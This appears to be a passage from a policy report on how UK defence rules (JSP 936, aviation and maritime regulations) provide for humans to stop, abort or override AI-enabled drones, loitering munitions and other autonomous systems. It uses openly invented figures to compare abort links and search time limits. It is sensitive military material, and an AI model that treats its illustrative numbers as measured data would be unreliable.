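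This training matters more for deactivation than its place in the directive suggests. If analysts practise finding tanks by eye every month, switching off a faulty recogniser only slows them down. If they haven't practised for two years, switching it off may leave the unit unable to find tanks, and the commander will be tempted to keep a bad system running. The card *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?* draws on work by the scholars Heather Roff and David Danks to raise a further difficulty. Operators can come to trust a simple tool because it behaves consistently, but a system that adapts may not keep behaving as it did in training, so what an operator learned about when to distrust last year's version may not apply to this year's.

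### A loitering munition in numbers

This example uses invented figures to compare a preset limit with an abort link. The Army launches a loitering munition to find an enemy armoured vehicle. Six civilian vehicles an hour enter the search area, and the munition misidentifies and attacks 1 per cent of them. On average, two enter during a 20-minute search, so the expected number of wrongful attacks is 2 × 0.01, or 0.02.

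Next, the Army adds an abort link that works 80 per cent of the time and an operator who catches half of the munition's errors. Together they prevent 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, of wrongful attacks, which leaves 0.012. If the Army instead halves the search to ten minutes, the munition meets one civilian vehicle on average and the figure falls to 0.01. Doing both gives 0.006.

Shorter searches also find fewer targets. The last column assumes that the munition's chance of finding and destroying its real target is 60 per cent in 20 minutes and 30 per cent in 10.

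| Safeguards | Wrongful attacks per launch | Per 1,000 launches | Per 1,000 targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute search only | 0.02 | 20 | 33 |
| 20-minute search with abort link | 0.012 | 12 | 20 |
| 10-minute search only | 0.01 | 10 | 33 |
| 10-minute search with abort link | 0.006 | 6 | 20 |

The shorter search is slightly better than the abort link when judged by launches. If the link works 80 per cent of the time, the operator would have to catch more than 62.5 per cent of the errors to do better than the shorter search. This supports the MOD's view that well-chosen limits can protect people as well as live supervision does.

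The abort link does better in the last column. If the Army needs to destroy a certain number of vehicles, halving the search time means launching twice as many munitions, and the total number of wrongful attacks stays the same. Whether a time limit saves civilians therefore depends on whether the Army gives up on the targets it misses or sends another munition after them. The abort link reduces the total because it prevents mistakes without preventing as many successful strikes. But an operator who wrongly calls off one sound attack in ten would raise the figure of 20 to about 22.

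The figures can also illustrate what "grossly disproportionate" might mean. Adding the link to 1,000 munitions with ten-minute timers would prevent four wrongful attacks. If each link cost £20,000, the Army would pay £20 million, or £5 million for each attack prevented. Each attack might kill one driver or a family of six. The MOD official accountable for the risk would have to judge whether the price was grossly disproportionate, and it isn't obvious that it would be.

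The calculation leaves out many factors, most of which reduce the benefit of having an operator. An enemy will jam the link where the fighting is heaviest. If the link works only 20 per cent of the time there, the operator prevents a tenth of wrongful attacks, and the expected number for a 20-minute search rises from 0.012 to 0.018. An enemy could also use the link to send the munition false orders to abort.

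The sum treats the operator's mistakes as independent of the munition's, but both may rely on the same grainy image. Both could mistake a farm lorry with a long pipe on its roof for a target. If the operator catches only a tenth of such errors, the figure is again about 0.018. The munition's mistakes are also not independent of one another. The UK Ministry of Defence warns in its munitions code that a software bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. A trained classifier can behave similarly, so an average error rate of 1 per cent might mean that the munition almost never attacks cars but attacks one common local model of van one time in five. In a district full of those vans, the real risk would be far higher, and a second munition would repeat the first one's mistake.

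Workload is missing too. One operator supervising eight munitions would have 16 civilian vehicles to watch for in 20 minutes, or one every 75 seconds on average. Two munitions might also dive at the same moment. An operator who catches half the errors when supervising one munition will probably catch a smaller share when supervising eight.

Even the shorter timer's benefit is uncertain, because it depends on when people travel. Six vehicles an hour could mean one every ten minutes or a convoy of six leaving a wedding. But the team can at least control and verify the length of the search, whereas the operator's success rate of one half is a guess. A team that has to produce evidence will therefore be drawn towards safeguards that it can measure easily.

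### Whether operators can intervene in time

Recent research gives reason to doubt that an operator would catch half of the errors, though it mostly comes from settings quite unlike an attack. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) examined when novices, intermediate users and experienced operators took over from a robot exploring an area. Most participants decided by watching how the robot behaved. Experienced operators tended to give it more time and stepped in only when they saw inefficiency or failure. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. A novice thought afterwards that intervening sooner would have been better.

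Patience is sensible with a robot that is stuck against a wall. An operator with the same habit would wait too long with a munition that dives straight down from 600 metres at 60 metres per second, because it hits the ground in ten seconds. A stuck robot visibly fails to move, but a munition that has mistaken a van for an armoured vehicle flies just as it would if it were right, so the operator has to recognise the van herself. Experience with reliable munitions might teach her to hold back, although the study did not test this.

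*Don't blame me* (2026) put people under more time pressure. Participants watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights, and a sound told them when a critical situation required them to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and they had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. The study measured how participants judged moral responsibility, not how well they prevented accidents, so it provides no success rate to replace the invented one half. The comparison is still useful because participants had a sound to alert them, a single drone to watch and a short list of actions, whereas an operator whose munition has misidentified a vehicle may get no alert, since the software that would raise it is the software that made the mistake.

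In the last trial, the researchers made every action lead to a crash so that all participants experienced at least one bad outcome. An operator in combat can face a similar situation. If the munition returns control to her three seconds before impact, she can be blamed for failing to stop it even though she had no real chance to. A team that assigns the abort decision to an operator under paragraph 125 should check that she would be able to prevent the harm.

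Some operators don't stop a system even when they have the time and means to do so. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people tend to let an automatic process continue when an emergency stop would cause a costly interruption and a slow restart. The paper proposes a control that interrupts the system only temporarily. In its example, a lorry driver pauses an automatic braking assistant, which switches itself back on after a set time and signals that it has done so.

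The idea would suit a loitering munition. If pressing abort destroys a £50,000 munition and lets the target escape, an operator who is 60 per cent sure the attack is a mistake may hesitate. If it makes the munition climb and circle for a minute while she looks again, she loses little by pressing it early. However, the munition should presumably resume its attack only on a positive order, not automatically. A braking assistant protects people when it switches itself back on, but a munition that resumes its attack because the operator was busy could kill them.

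Pressure from colleagues and superiors can also discourage operators from challenging flawed outputs. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), such institutional pressure and over-reliance on opaque systems can arise whether a state requires "meaningful human control" or, as the United States does, "appropriate human judgment". The Patriot crew of 2003 had likewise learned to trust its system. The paper recommends rigorous testing of behaviour alongside either standard.

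A British team could measure how well its own operators perform by flying the munition without a warhead over a training area and sending civilian vans and lorries through the search box. It would count how many false attacks the operators break off, first with a clear link and one munition each, then with jamming and eight munitions each. The result would replace the invented figure of one half, and paragraph 125 would be the natural place to record it. JSP 936 gives teams good reason to run such a trial but does not specifically require one.

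## Who checks compliance with JSP 936, and how far it has got

JSP 936 leaves much to the judgement of project teams, including how long a munition may search, what counts as safe behaviour outside the design conditions and whether an abort link is worth fitting. If British policy relies on assurance instead of a general duty to fit an off-switch, somebody has to check those decisions, preferably before the system is fielded.

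### From the project team to the Second Permanent Secretary

The team that builds a robotic vehicle to patrol an Army camp at night also gathers the first evidence about it, ideally including evidence that the remote stop button works. Under JSP 936, the team must identify the Army's RAISO. If the project is "medium or high risk", its Senior Responsible Owner, the official answerable for delivering it, must tell the RAISO about it. The RAISO must make sure that the Army's AI projects have appropriate assurance. Every year, the executive board of each TLB must send the Second Permanent Secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, supported by "appropriate, auditable evidence".

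Nobody at the top of this chain is required to have seen a system's stop button. *Laying the Groundwork* says that RAISOs do not test or certify systems and can delegate some of their responsibilities to specialists. The Army's annual statement therefore mainly provides assurance about a process. This is reasonable in a large organisation, since no board could inspect every image recogniser, but a poor test at the bottom can go unnoticed by those above. "Auditable" means only that somebody could check the evidence. Paragraph 99, which creates the duty to provide the statement, does not require an audit, list what a statement must cover or explain what happens if the Second Permanent Secretary finds one unconvincing.

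The directive recommends an independent check but does not require one. Large projects, projects with significant ethical risk and teams that regularly produce AI "should" have at least an Ethics Manager and an independent mechanism for ethics assurance. A safety or quality manager can also serve as the Ethics Manager if competent and independent enough. A team may do without the independent check if it can justify that decision, but each organisation must still report on itself.

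A missing stop function is more likely to be noticed when a system is transferred between organisations. If a research organisation passes the vehicle to the Army, the research organisation's RAISO must ensure that the Army has proper lines of accountability, and the Army's RAISO must "understand and accept the risk" of using it. An officer who must personally accept the risk has a strong reason to ask how soldiers would stop the vehicle, and can refuse it if the answer is poor. *Laying the Groundwork* predicts that such transfers will become more common.

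The Second Permanent Secretary approves the systems with the highest ethical risk and receives the annual statements, and also opened a meeting of the ethics panel in May 2024. Staff must consult the DAU, which writes the policy, before communicating publicly about ethically sensitive work. According to the Ministry of Defence, senior leaders' reviews of ethical risk give assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". This chain of assurance does not include an inspector from outside the ministry.

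### What the first statements reported

By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated a RAISO. They ranged from the Army to Sheffield Forgemasters, a steel company that the MOD owns. Over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, so up to eight may not have. A minority were not yet using AI, which may partly explain this. The MOD said its implementation of responsible AI was at a "formative stage".

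The biggest problem in all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Some RAISOs relied on technical experts who helped alongside their main jobs. That worked for selected projects but seems unlikely to work for a service with dozens of projects. The report recommends working-level responsible AI officers inside military units, who could record incidents and pass concerns up to the RAISO. An analyst would then have someone to contact if an image recogniser started raising too many false alarms.

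The MOD concluded that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. An outsider cannot easily test that conclusion, because the report gives no number of AI systems, no breakdown by risk rating and no count of systems halted under paragraph 91. It also does not discuss override or shutdown. Its explanation of context-appropriate human involvement ties the need for "human interventions" to people's legal obligations in their particular roles.

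On that view, an officer needs to be able to intervene in an attack to the extent that the law requires the officer to intervene. But on the more usual reading, the legal duty to cancel an attack lasts only as long as the attacker is able to cancel it. If that reading is right, an officer who launches a munition with no receiver has no legal duty to intervene after launch, and that view gives no reason to add a receiver. JSP 936's demand for meaningful control over a system's effects is a better reason to ask for one.

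The organisations' knowledge of what AI they have is also incomplete. The cover note to JSP 936 told them to identify the AI they were using, developing or planning, and a year later "most" had a strong understanding of it. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November 2026 that, according to a freedom of information response, the MOD leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This finding concerns everyday uses of AI, such as drafting policy papers, and does not suggest that the MOD fails to track its weapons.

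### Early users and the ethics panel

The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, which buys and supports the Royal Navy's submarines, were among the first to apply JSP 936. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024) records that both briefed the panel in May 2024. The Army was setting up an AI centre to gather information on all its AI, support its responsible senior officer and prepare for the compliance statements. The agency was fitting AI into its existing safety procedures, including "risk balance cases", which are presumably written arguments for accepting a risk because of the expected benefit. The minutes describe organisation and preparation but mention no particular system that either body had assessed or stopped.

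The agency also repeated a public commitment that humans will keep control of Britain's nuclear weapons "at all times", however the country uses AI in its strategic systems. This is much firmer than the standard for other weapons, which varies with context. It promises human control rather than an off-switch, but it shows that the MOD will make an unconditional commitment when the stakes are high enough.

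During the discussion, somebody suggested that suppliers should build in "a dial for human involvement" so that users could set the right limits. Such a dial could help to stop a system if people could turn it while the system was running. For example, the operator of a loitering munition could take it out of autonomous operation by turning the dial to full human control in mid-flight. A dial that she could turn only before launch would be another way of choosing preset limits. The minutes do not record which kind the speaker meant.

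The panel also discussed Urgent Capability Requirements, the MOD's process for buying equipment quickly. This leaves less time for testing, and the equipment's behaviour is harder to predict. One suggestion was to compensate with more explainable systems. That would be difficult with machine learning, whose individual decisions may be impossible to explain. Another comment was that sacrificing robustness and reliability for speed would be questionable, which made good human-machine teaming more important. The minutes do not record anyone proposing an abort function, which would be an obvious way to compensate for limited testing.

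The panel, created in 2021, had met ten times by October 2025 and met again that December. It has no role in JSP 936's table of approvals, so a long gap between meetings would not delay any project. But the MOD would go without regular criticism from people who do not work for it, and there would be no new minutes, which are one of the few public records of how officials are applying the policy.

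### Part 2, the Handbook and the two-yearly review

Part 2 of JSP 936 is the natural place for practical questions about stopping a system. In Part 1, the Ministry of Defence promised that Part 2 would contain more detail on the RAISO's duties, guidance on AI life cycles and a framework for assessing ethical risk. The provisional material included guidance for RAISOs, a template for describing a model, a risk management framework, case studies and sets of assurance questions. None of these descriptions mentions override, shutdown or reverting to other methods. The assurance questions follow the stages of a system's life, so a question about any of these would fit among them.

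Part 2 may cover deactivation, but the evidence is weak. *Supporting Resources*, the web page that lists the Part 2 toolkit as unavailable to the public, says the training cards refer to the toolkit's content throughout. One of those cards recommends "activation and deactivation protocols". The recommendation may come from Part 2 or from the academics who wrote the card, and only people with access to the toolkit can tell which.

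Whittaker describes the templates, roles, evidence requirements and escalation routes in the 2026 AI Practitioner's Handbook, but does not mention override, shutdown or reversion. The Handbook does encourage teams to include people from business, technical and user groups. This could matter in practice, because a soldier who has to walk beside a robotic vehicle is more likely than its programmer to ask how to stop it.

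CSIS recommends that the Defence AI Centre publish the minimum assurance needed at each level of ethical risk. Without such a minimum, a RAISO told that an abort link passed all 20 of its tests has no common standard for deciding whether 20 is enough. A link that fails 10 per cent of the time would still pass 20 tests in a row about 12 per cent of the time. That might be enough evidence for a low-risk system, but a weapon would probably need more.

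The MOD committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years. Version 1.1 appeared in November 2024, so a review was due by November 2026, or by about May 2026 if the MOD counts from the internal release. It is unclear whether the review has produced a new version. The MOD could meet its commitment without changing the directive, since it promised only a review.

### The push for speed in June 2026

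The MOD's leaders have meanwhile asked staff to adopt AI much faster. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) is a letter to staff from John Healey (then Defence Secretary), the Chief of the Defence Staff and three other senior leaders. They warned that Britain would lose its operational advantage unless it adopted AI faster than its adversaries, and wanted staff to move away from "scepticism and occasional use". They promised a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI, with detailed action plans from each area of defence.

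The letter also announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID), which Knighton presented to the technology industry in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*. Its four areas of work are combining intelligence, understanding the electromagnetic environment, automating military planning and using swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems.

Swarms make it harder to call off an attack. Suppose an operator recalls a swarm of 50 drones, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the order. All 50 would receive it only about 8 per cent of the time, and on average two or three would carry on. Sending the order three times would raise the chance of reaching every drone to over 99 per cent if each attempt were independent, but an enemy jammer that blocks the first transmission will probably block the next two as well. The drones could pass the order to one another, but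 they might also pass on a false order. A timer in each drone would work without a communications link.

Swarms also make assurance harder. Paragraph 82 of JSP 936 requires teams to consider effects that may emerge when systems interact, and whether one failure could set off others. A team could test a single drone thoroughly without learning what 50 of them do when two of them classify a target differently.

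In the letter, the leaders committed to developing the MOD's "legal and ethical framework for the use of AI". This is the last of eleven actions under "People and Culture" and has no deadline. The leaders call for AI to be "applied responsibly and ethically", but they do not mention JSP 936, RAISOs, the ethics panel or human control. They encourage staff to be bold, but the letter does not suspend JSP 936, so staff must still follow it. However, a project manager who has to choose between a month of override trials and an early delivery date will probably notice that the leaders emphasised speed.

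The MOD could strengthen the checking through one of the letter's actions, a plan to explore with the government's AI Security Institute how to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". It already has a pilot, the AI Model Arena, which according to CSIS tests models in realistic military conditions and against deliberate interference. CSIS wants the MOD to fund the arena permanently and connect its results to the monitoring of systems in service. A rapid evaluation of a model would still not show whether a vehicle's brakes respond to the stop command, which requires testing the whole vehicle.

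In the months after the letter, Healey resigned, Dan Jarvis succeeded him, Wes Streeting soon replaced Jarvis, and Andy Burnham became prime minister, according to *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), an update by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. The government also published its long-delayed Defence Investment Plan, under which, CSIS reports, it aims to spend 10 per cent of the equipment budget on novel technologies, including AI. On 22 September, according to Cole and Wilkinson, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, partly to make it easier for the two countries' forces to work together. Funding and partnerships have therefore moved ahead, but it is less clear whether the strategic approach and the ethical framework have kept pace.

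### Buying AI from companies and allies

The MOD must have as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops itself. If a supplier's evidence falls short, the MOD team may have to develop its own way to fill the gap. The team must also require suppliers to show competence proportionate to the intended use. A supplier that builds on someone else's software, as most do, must provide "compelling arguments" that this has not undermined confidence in the result.

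These rules could exclude more products than the MOD's leaders would like. Paragraph 202 requires the MOD to assure and document the origin of all of an AI system's training and test data. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, rarely disclose their training data in full. On a literal reading, few of those models would pass, yet the stated aim in the June letter is to make them available at every security classification. Teams will presumably rely on the tailoring rule.

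The rules are stricter for AI that Britain receives from allies than for AI it shares with them. When Britain receives AI, the RAISO must be satisfied that it meets British policy. This duty includes a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance and applies even if British staff will train the model further. When Britain shares its own AI, the RAISO only "should" be satisfied, "as far as possible", that the recipient will use it in line with British policy.

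The Ministry of Defence admits in paragraph 111 that partners may use British AI in ways that conflict with its policy. Britain might, for example, give a partner an image recogniser on the understanding that analysts will check every alarm, and the partner might then connect it directly to its guns. The paragraphs on sharing do not require Britain to keep any means of withdrawing the recogniser. If Britain did keep one, the partner would have the same complaint that some people in Westminster now have about American technology, that the supplier could withdraw it.

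### When someone else holds the switch

British politicians worry about a "kill switch" that would stop a system against its users' wishes. Stan (2026), in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*, reports that George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, thinks the country needs its own AI so that it does not depend on foreign systems that others could cut off. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, similarly argues from American restrictions on the AI company Anthropic that the government cannot rely on allies and should sort out funding for start-ups and build more of the technology at home.

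A supplier or ally could do this without a secret button, depending largely on where the software runs and who has the right to change it.

| What the supplier or ally does | Effect on the British system | Most useful precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off access to a model on its own servers | Stops at once | A copy that the MOD can run itself |
| Refuses to update or retrain the model | Keeps working, but may become less accurate | Rights to the model and its training data |
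| Uses export law to forbid changes | Keeps working, but the MOD cannot adapt it lawfully | A check of export restrictions before purchase |

JSP 936 touches on all three precautions. Under paragraph 203, contract terms should take account of access to data, algorithms and finished models throughout a system's life. Under paragraph 204, an assessment of foreign export controls should cover data as well as algorithms and models, so that the MOD has the "necessary Freedom of Action" to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate the AI. Both paragraphs use "should", so a team with a good reason could buy a system without this freedom of action, although CSIS treats it as a requirement.

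CSIS also points out that a right of access is little use if the supplier goes bankrupt or refuses to comply. It proposes that larger AI contracts require the supplier to deposit the model, its training data and its configuration files with a neutral third party, from whom the MOD could recover them. The contract would also give the MOD "step-in rights", which normally allow a customer to take over a failing service, and name a replacement supplier in advance. Suppliers would have to disclose the other models and components in their products and the countries where those products run. The disclosure requirement seems the easiest to adopt and would show the MOD how exposed it is.

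The deposit is harder to arrange because the most advanced AI companies may refuse to hand over their most valuable asset, and a US export ban might stop a third party based there from releasing the files. Even with the files, the MOD would need enough computing power and skilled staff to run the model, and its own organisations report a shortage of skilled staff.

CSIS also proposes a minimum notice period before a supplier can withdraw or materially change a service, but does not suggest how long it should be. The MOD's new fast route for buying software takes about three months to award a contract, so a supplier that gave 30 days' notice could leave a unit without its model for about two months, plus the time needed to test and install a replacement. Six months' notice would be safer for a system used in operations. Such a contract protects much better against a supplier's commercial decision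 than against a foreign government, which can order the company to stop at once.

In the Chatham House article *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, Tinline (2026) argues that Britain can develop AI and other advanced capabilities without giving up either its autonomy or the transatlantic alliance. He accepts that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology and that using it reduces British sovereignty.

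Cole and Wilkinson expect the reliance on American technology to continue, so they focus on limiting its risks. They call for investment in guardrails such as mandatory testing and transparency about how the government puts its policy into practice, and want Britain to help shape the international governance of military AI. Their proposals would do more than home-grown technology to help a British operator stop a system that is going wrong. Owning a munition's software outright would prevent an ally from disabling it, but would not provide the receiver that an operator needs to call off an attack. A mandatory test could include recalling the munition in flight, and the results could be published as far as security allows.

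## Stopping requirements in safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and vessels

Under the 2022 policy, the MOD's existing safety regimes still apply to systems that contain AI. Drones and uncrewed boats that use AI are therefore still covered by the safety rules for aircraft and vessels, which could include a duty to be able to stop them. Those rules will apply to a growing fleet, since the Defence Investment Plan sets aside £5 billion for military drones, according to Drone Wars UK.

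### Drone categories and the force of each rule

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulates air safety for the MOD and publishes its rules as numbered Regulatory Articles (RAs). Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1600*, every drone on the military register needs a category, which depends on the danger it poses to people on the ground and to other aircraft:

- Open: under 25 kg, normally flown within the pilot's sight and no higher than 120 metres.
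- Specific S1: under 25 kg, flown beyond the pilot's sight but normally within 2 km.
- Specific S2: any weight, at any distance.
- Certified: drones that the MAA considers too dangerous to fly without formal certification.

An article can have three layers. A regulation uses "shall" and is binding. "Acceptable means of compliance" use "should" and describe a way of meeting the regulation that the MAA will accept. Guidance explains and suggests. A "should" in the acceptable means of compliance is firmer than one in JSP 936, because an organisation that wants to comply in another way has to apply to the MAA for permission, while a team can depart from a "should" in JSP 936 without anyone's permission.

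The articles that matter most for stopping are the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1604*, on S1 drones, and *RA 2320*, on S2 and Certified aircraft.

| Provision | S1 drones (RA 1604) | S2 and Certified aircraft (RA 2320) |
|---|---|---|
| Written orders on managing the control link | Acceptable means of compliance | Regulation |
| Procedures for losing the link | Acceptable means of compliance | Acceptable means of compliance |
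| Pilot able to intervene at once in automated flight, or extra precautions | None | Acceptable means of compliance |
| Flight termination | Lost-link procedures may aim at "safe termination"; guidance mentions a separate termination system as an option | Acceptable means of compliance: orders should include termination protocols |

### When an aircraft loses its link

Under the binding rule on data links in RA 2320, those answerable for the aircraft's safe operation "shall detail in orders" the protocols for managing those links. The Military Aviation Authority sets out the content of those orders in the acceptable means of compliance.

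In an example with invented figures, a 600 kg surveillance aircraft is 80 km from its ground station and flying at 50 metres per second when the link fails. The steps follow the article.

1. Before take-off, the crew has planned for the loss. The orders give automated recovery routes and heights, and the emergency recovery locations.
2. The aircraft detects the silence. If its designers set it to wait 30 seconds in case the signal returns, it flies another 1.5 km on its last instructions.
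3. It turns on to the stored route. Its transponder, which identifies it to radar, can send a code that marks it as out of contact.
4. The crew calls the agencies listed in the orders, such as air traffic control, which can keep other aircraft clear.
5. If the link returns, the crew can take over again. If it doesn't, the aircraft flies to a recovery site and lands by itself.
6. If the aircraft can't reach a site, the termination protocol applies. It might cut its engine and come down in an empty stretch of sea.

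A crew with no link to the aircraft cannot order the termination in step 6, so either onboard software must trigger it or the aircraft needs a second receiver on a separate channel. RA 2320 calls for termination protocols but does not state that an aircraft must carry a termination device. An operator could presumably write that the aircraft has none and will run out of fuel inside a closed danger area. The operator might still have to fit one to meet the duty to keep the risk of collision as low as reasonably practicable.

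A link can also fail in one direction, so that the pilot can send commands but can no longer see what the aircraft is doing. If that makes safe control impossible, the crew should follow the lost-link procedures. The same applies if a fire forces the crew out of the control station. In these cases a person deliberately leaves the aircraft to its automation instead of disengaging it, because following a stored route is safer than being controlled by a pilot who cannot see what the aircraft is doing.

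For S1 drones, the Military Aviation Authority wants lost-link procedures with the same aims, namely safe flight or safe termination, separation from other aircraft, and recovery. The officer responsible must also keep the drone inside airspace set aside for it. A drone flying towards the boundary at 19 metres per second travels 190 metres before it begins to turn if its software waits ten seconds to react. The unit could keep the drone more than 190 metres from the boundary, or fit an independent termination system. The guidance mentions both methods but does not require either.

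Terminating a flight can itself be dangerous. A 25 kg drone flying at 19 metres per second has about 4.5 kilojoules of kinetic energy. If its motors switch off at 120 metres, it could hit the ground with about 34 kilojoules, ignoring air resistance. That is harmless over an empty range, but over a camp it would be better to let the drone fly home.

### Whether a pilot must be able to intervene

RA 2320 also covers normal flights. During planned periods of automated flight, the pilot or the drone's commander should be able to "intervene immediately at any stage of the flight". JSP 936 has no equally direct provision on intervening while a machine is moving.

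The same sentence makes an exception where immediate intervention isn't possible. The operating organisation should then specify additional mitigation in its orders, such as lost-link procedures. The 2022 policy on weapons similarly allows either live supervision or arrangements made in advance. The MAA's examples are handing an aircraft from one control station to another and automated take-offs and landings, all of which are brief. Relying on the exception for a six-hour flight would stretch it, although the wording sets no time limit.

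The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1600* defines autonomous operations as those in which a drone operates "without the RP [remote pilot] being able to intervene". The definition excludes emergency procedures. The regulation allows autonomous operations in every category, provided that procedures cover whatever the pilot is not directly controlling, including a lost link. *RA 1601* repeats the permission for drones under 250 grams.

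Under JSP 936, by contrast, a drone counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can recall it. By the MAA's definition, the recall link would take that drone's flight out of the autonomous class. A team could therefore correctly describe the same flight as autonomous in its AI paperwork and automated in its aviation paperwork. The MAA's definition is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a flight can be stopped, because the pilot cannot step in during any flight it classes as autonomous.

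### Checks on small drones since June 2026

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has stopped issuing a separate clearance letter for each new Open or S1 application because the number of small drones has grown so quickly. It now approves the unit instead, under a named responsible officer, through a scheme introduced in *Replacement of the Letter of Endorsed Categorisation model with an Operator Identification* (2026). Old letters remain valid until they expire or until 30 April 2028, whichever comes first.

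Before a military unit can fly S1 drones under the scheme, a separate assurance organisation must endorse the unit's application. The assurers' checks include whether the unit has written emergency procedures for lost links and for "flyaways", in which a drone flies off without obeying its pilot. They must examine swarms and autonomous features more closely. For swarms, they consider the pilot's workload and how the drones recover from failures. JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, a similar independent check for AI ethics.

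The MAA may approve Open drones before any assurer has looked at the unit. A unit that adds a drone with a standard conformity marking to its approval also no longer has to send the MAA the technical form that describes lost-link behaviour, failsafe features and any termination system. The unit should still cover these points in its orders, and assurers will check them. But a unit that has misunderstood its drone's lost-link behaviour may fly it for some time before anyone notices.

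The scheme is firmer about withdrawing approval. If a unit breaches its approval without an operational reason, or if an assurer raises concerns, the MAA may suspend the approval immediately while it investigates. RA 1604 also directs the responsible officer to stop operations if the risks are no longer tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Unlike paragraph 91 of JSP 936, which names nobody, the aviation rules for small drones therefore name an officer and a regulator.

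### Exceptions for combat

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA)'s flying rules, the *2000 Series (FLY) Regulatory Articles (RA)*, which include RA 2320, apply to operations, including in war, as well as to training. They exclude Open and S1 drones, which have their own articles. Under *Regulatory Article 1605*, the MAA can also agree exceptions for a particular S2 aircraft and record them in that aircraft's clearance.

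RA 1604 has a procedure for urgent cases. For example, a unit with clearance to fly out to 2 km might learn that an enemy mortar team is 3 km away. The responsible officer tells the operational commander how flying further would increase the risk, for instance because the link is weaker at that distance. Someone must assess the effect on third parties, such as civilians in the area and crewed aircraft. The commander then has to accept the risk and record the decision, and the longer flights must stop as soon as the need has passed. If there is no time for paperwork, the officer must be able to show a suitable risk analysis afterwards. A footnote likewise allows an organisation to depart from the regulations generally if it can later offer "a convincing case".

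A commander could use this procedure to fly a drone even if nobody had checked what it does when it loses its control link. The procedure at least identifies who accepts the risk, which the tailoring paragraphs of JSP 936 do not. The duty to halt in paragraph 91 of the AI directive has no such exception, so it might still apply to a drone that falls within the aviation exception.

British forces may also fly drones in another country's airspace without its consent, where the law of armed conflict or a UN Security Council resolution allows it. The Military Aviation Authority's *Operating Uncrewed Air Systems Outside of UK Territorial Airspace* (2026) keeps such flights under "due regard", so the military operator is responsible for avoiding other aircraft instead of following the usual international procedures. S1 drones on due-regard flights outside British territorial airspace no longer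 need airspace set aside for them. If one of these drones loses its link, it has fewer safeguards against hitting other aircraft, so its stored route matters more.

### Munitions

An application to operate an armed S2 or Certified drone should describe the type of munition and how the drone will deploy it. For approval of the munition itself, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) refers applicants to a separate regulator for ordnance, munitions and explosives. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 02.OME regulations* (2020) apply to everyone in the MOD with safety duties for buying munitions and managing them in service and on operations. The MAA's *1000 Series (GEN) Regulatory Articles* list a separate article, RA 1350, on releasing weapons from aircraft.

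RA 1600 and RA 2320, the articles on drones, contain no requirement to be able to abort a weapon in flight. Any such requirement would more naturally belong in the munitions rules, and its absence from the drone articles does not show whether the munitions rules contain one.

It is also unclear which regime covers loitering munitions, which are both aircraft and weapons. The MAA lists "loitering munition" among the terms relevant to its drone rules, so it presumably expects those rules to apply to at least some of them, but RA 1600 does not assign them to a category.

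### Uncrewed vessels

The rules for vessels are less settled. *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty asked what progress the MOD had made since July on regulating and classifying uncrewed surface vessels. The defence minister Luke Pollard replied that work was continuing with the Defence Maritime Regulator to "implement and inform" the current framework, and that all autonomous systems operated by the Royal Navy come under the Defence Maritime Regulations. The MOD is also working with other departments so that its arrangements fit the wider British system.

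A new edition of those regulations has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the Defence Maritime Regulator's *Issue of New DSA02 DMR Regulations 2026 Edition* (2025). Pollard's answer confirms that the regulations apply to the Navy's uncrewed boats, but it gives no details about emergency stops or loss of control and identifies no civil code that covers them. It therefore does not establish whether a naval boat must have an emergency stop.

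An emergency stop would be easier to use on a boat than on an aircraft, because a boat stays afloat with its engine off. At 25 knots, a boat that keeps going after losing its link covers about 770 metres a minute, so cutting the engine early could prevent a collision. But a one-knot current would carry the stopped boat almost 2 km in an hour, perhaps into a shipping lane, and an enemy could board it.

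### A safe flight to the wrong target

The MAA's categories depend on a drone's weight, speed, range and surroundings. Two armed drones alike in all of these would fall into the same category even if one mistook 1 per cent of civilian vans for military vehicles and the other mistook 20 per cent. An armed drone below the Certified category needs a special clearance, but the checklist covers matters such as airspace, populated areas and training, and does not include how often the drone misidentifies a target.

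The accident-reporting rules have the same limit. In RA 1604, the Military Aviation Authority does not normally treat the planned destruction of a drone as a reportable event, though the responsible officer can decide otherwise. A significant departure from the intended flight path must always be reported. So a unit must report an attack drone that misses a tank and hits an empty field. That requirement does not apply if the drone follows its intended path into a civilian van that someone mistook for a tank, though a civilian death would presumably lead to an inquiry under other rules.

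How far stopping the vehicle also stops the attack depends on the weapon:

- When an aircraft carries a missile, a pilot who can intervene at any stage of the flight can turn it away before launch. After launch, the aircraft's termination system has no effect on the missile.
- When the drone is itself the weapon, terminating its flight calls off the attack. A device fitted to protect people on a training range could spare a bus full of passengers in wartime, provided that the unit doesn't remove it and the operator still has a link.
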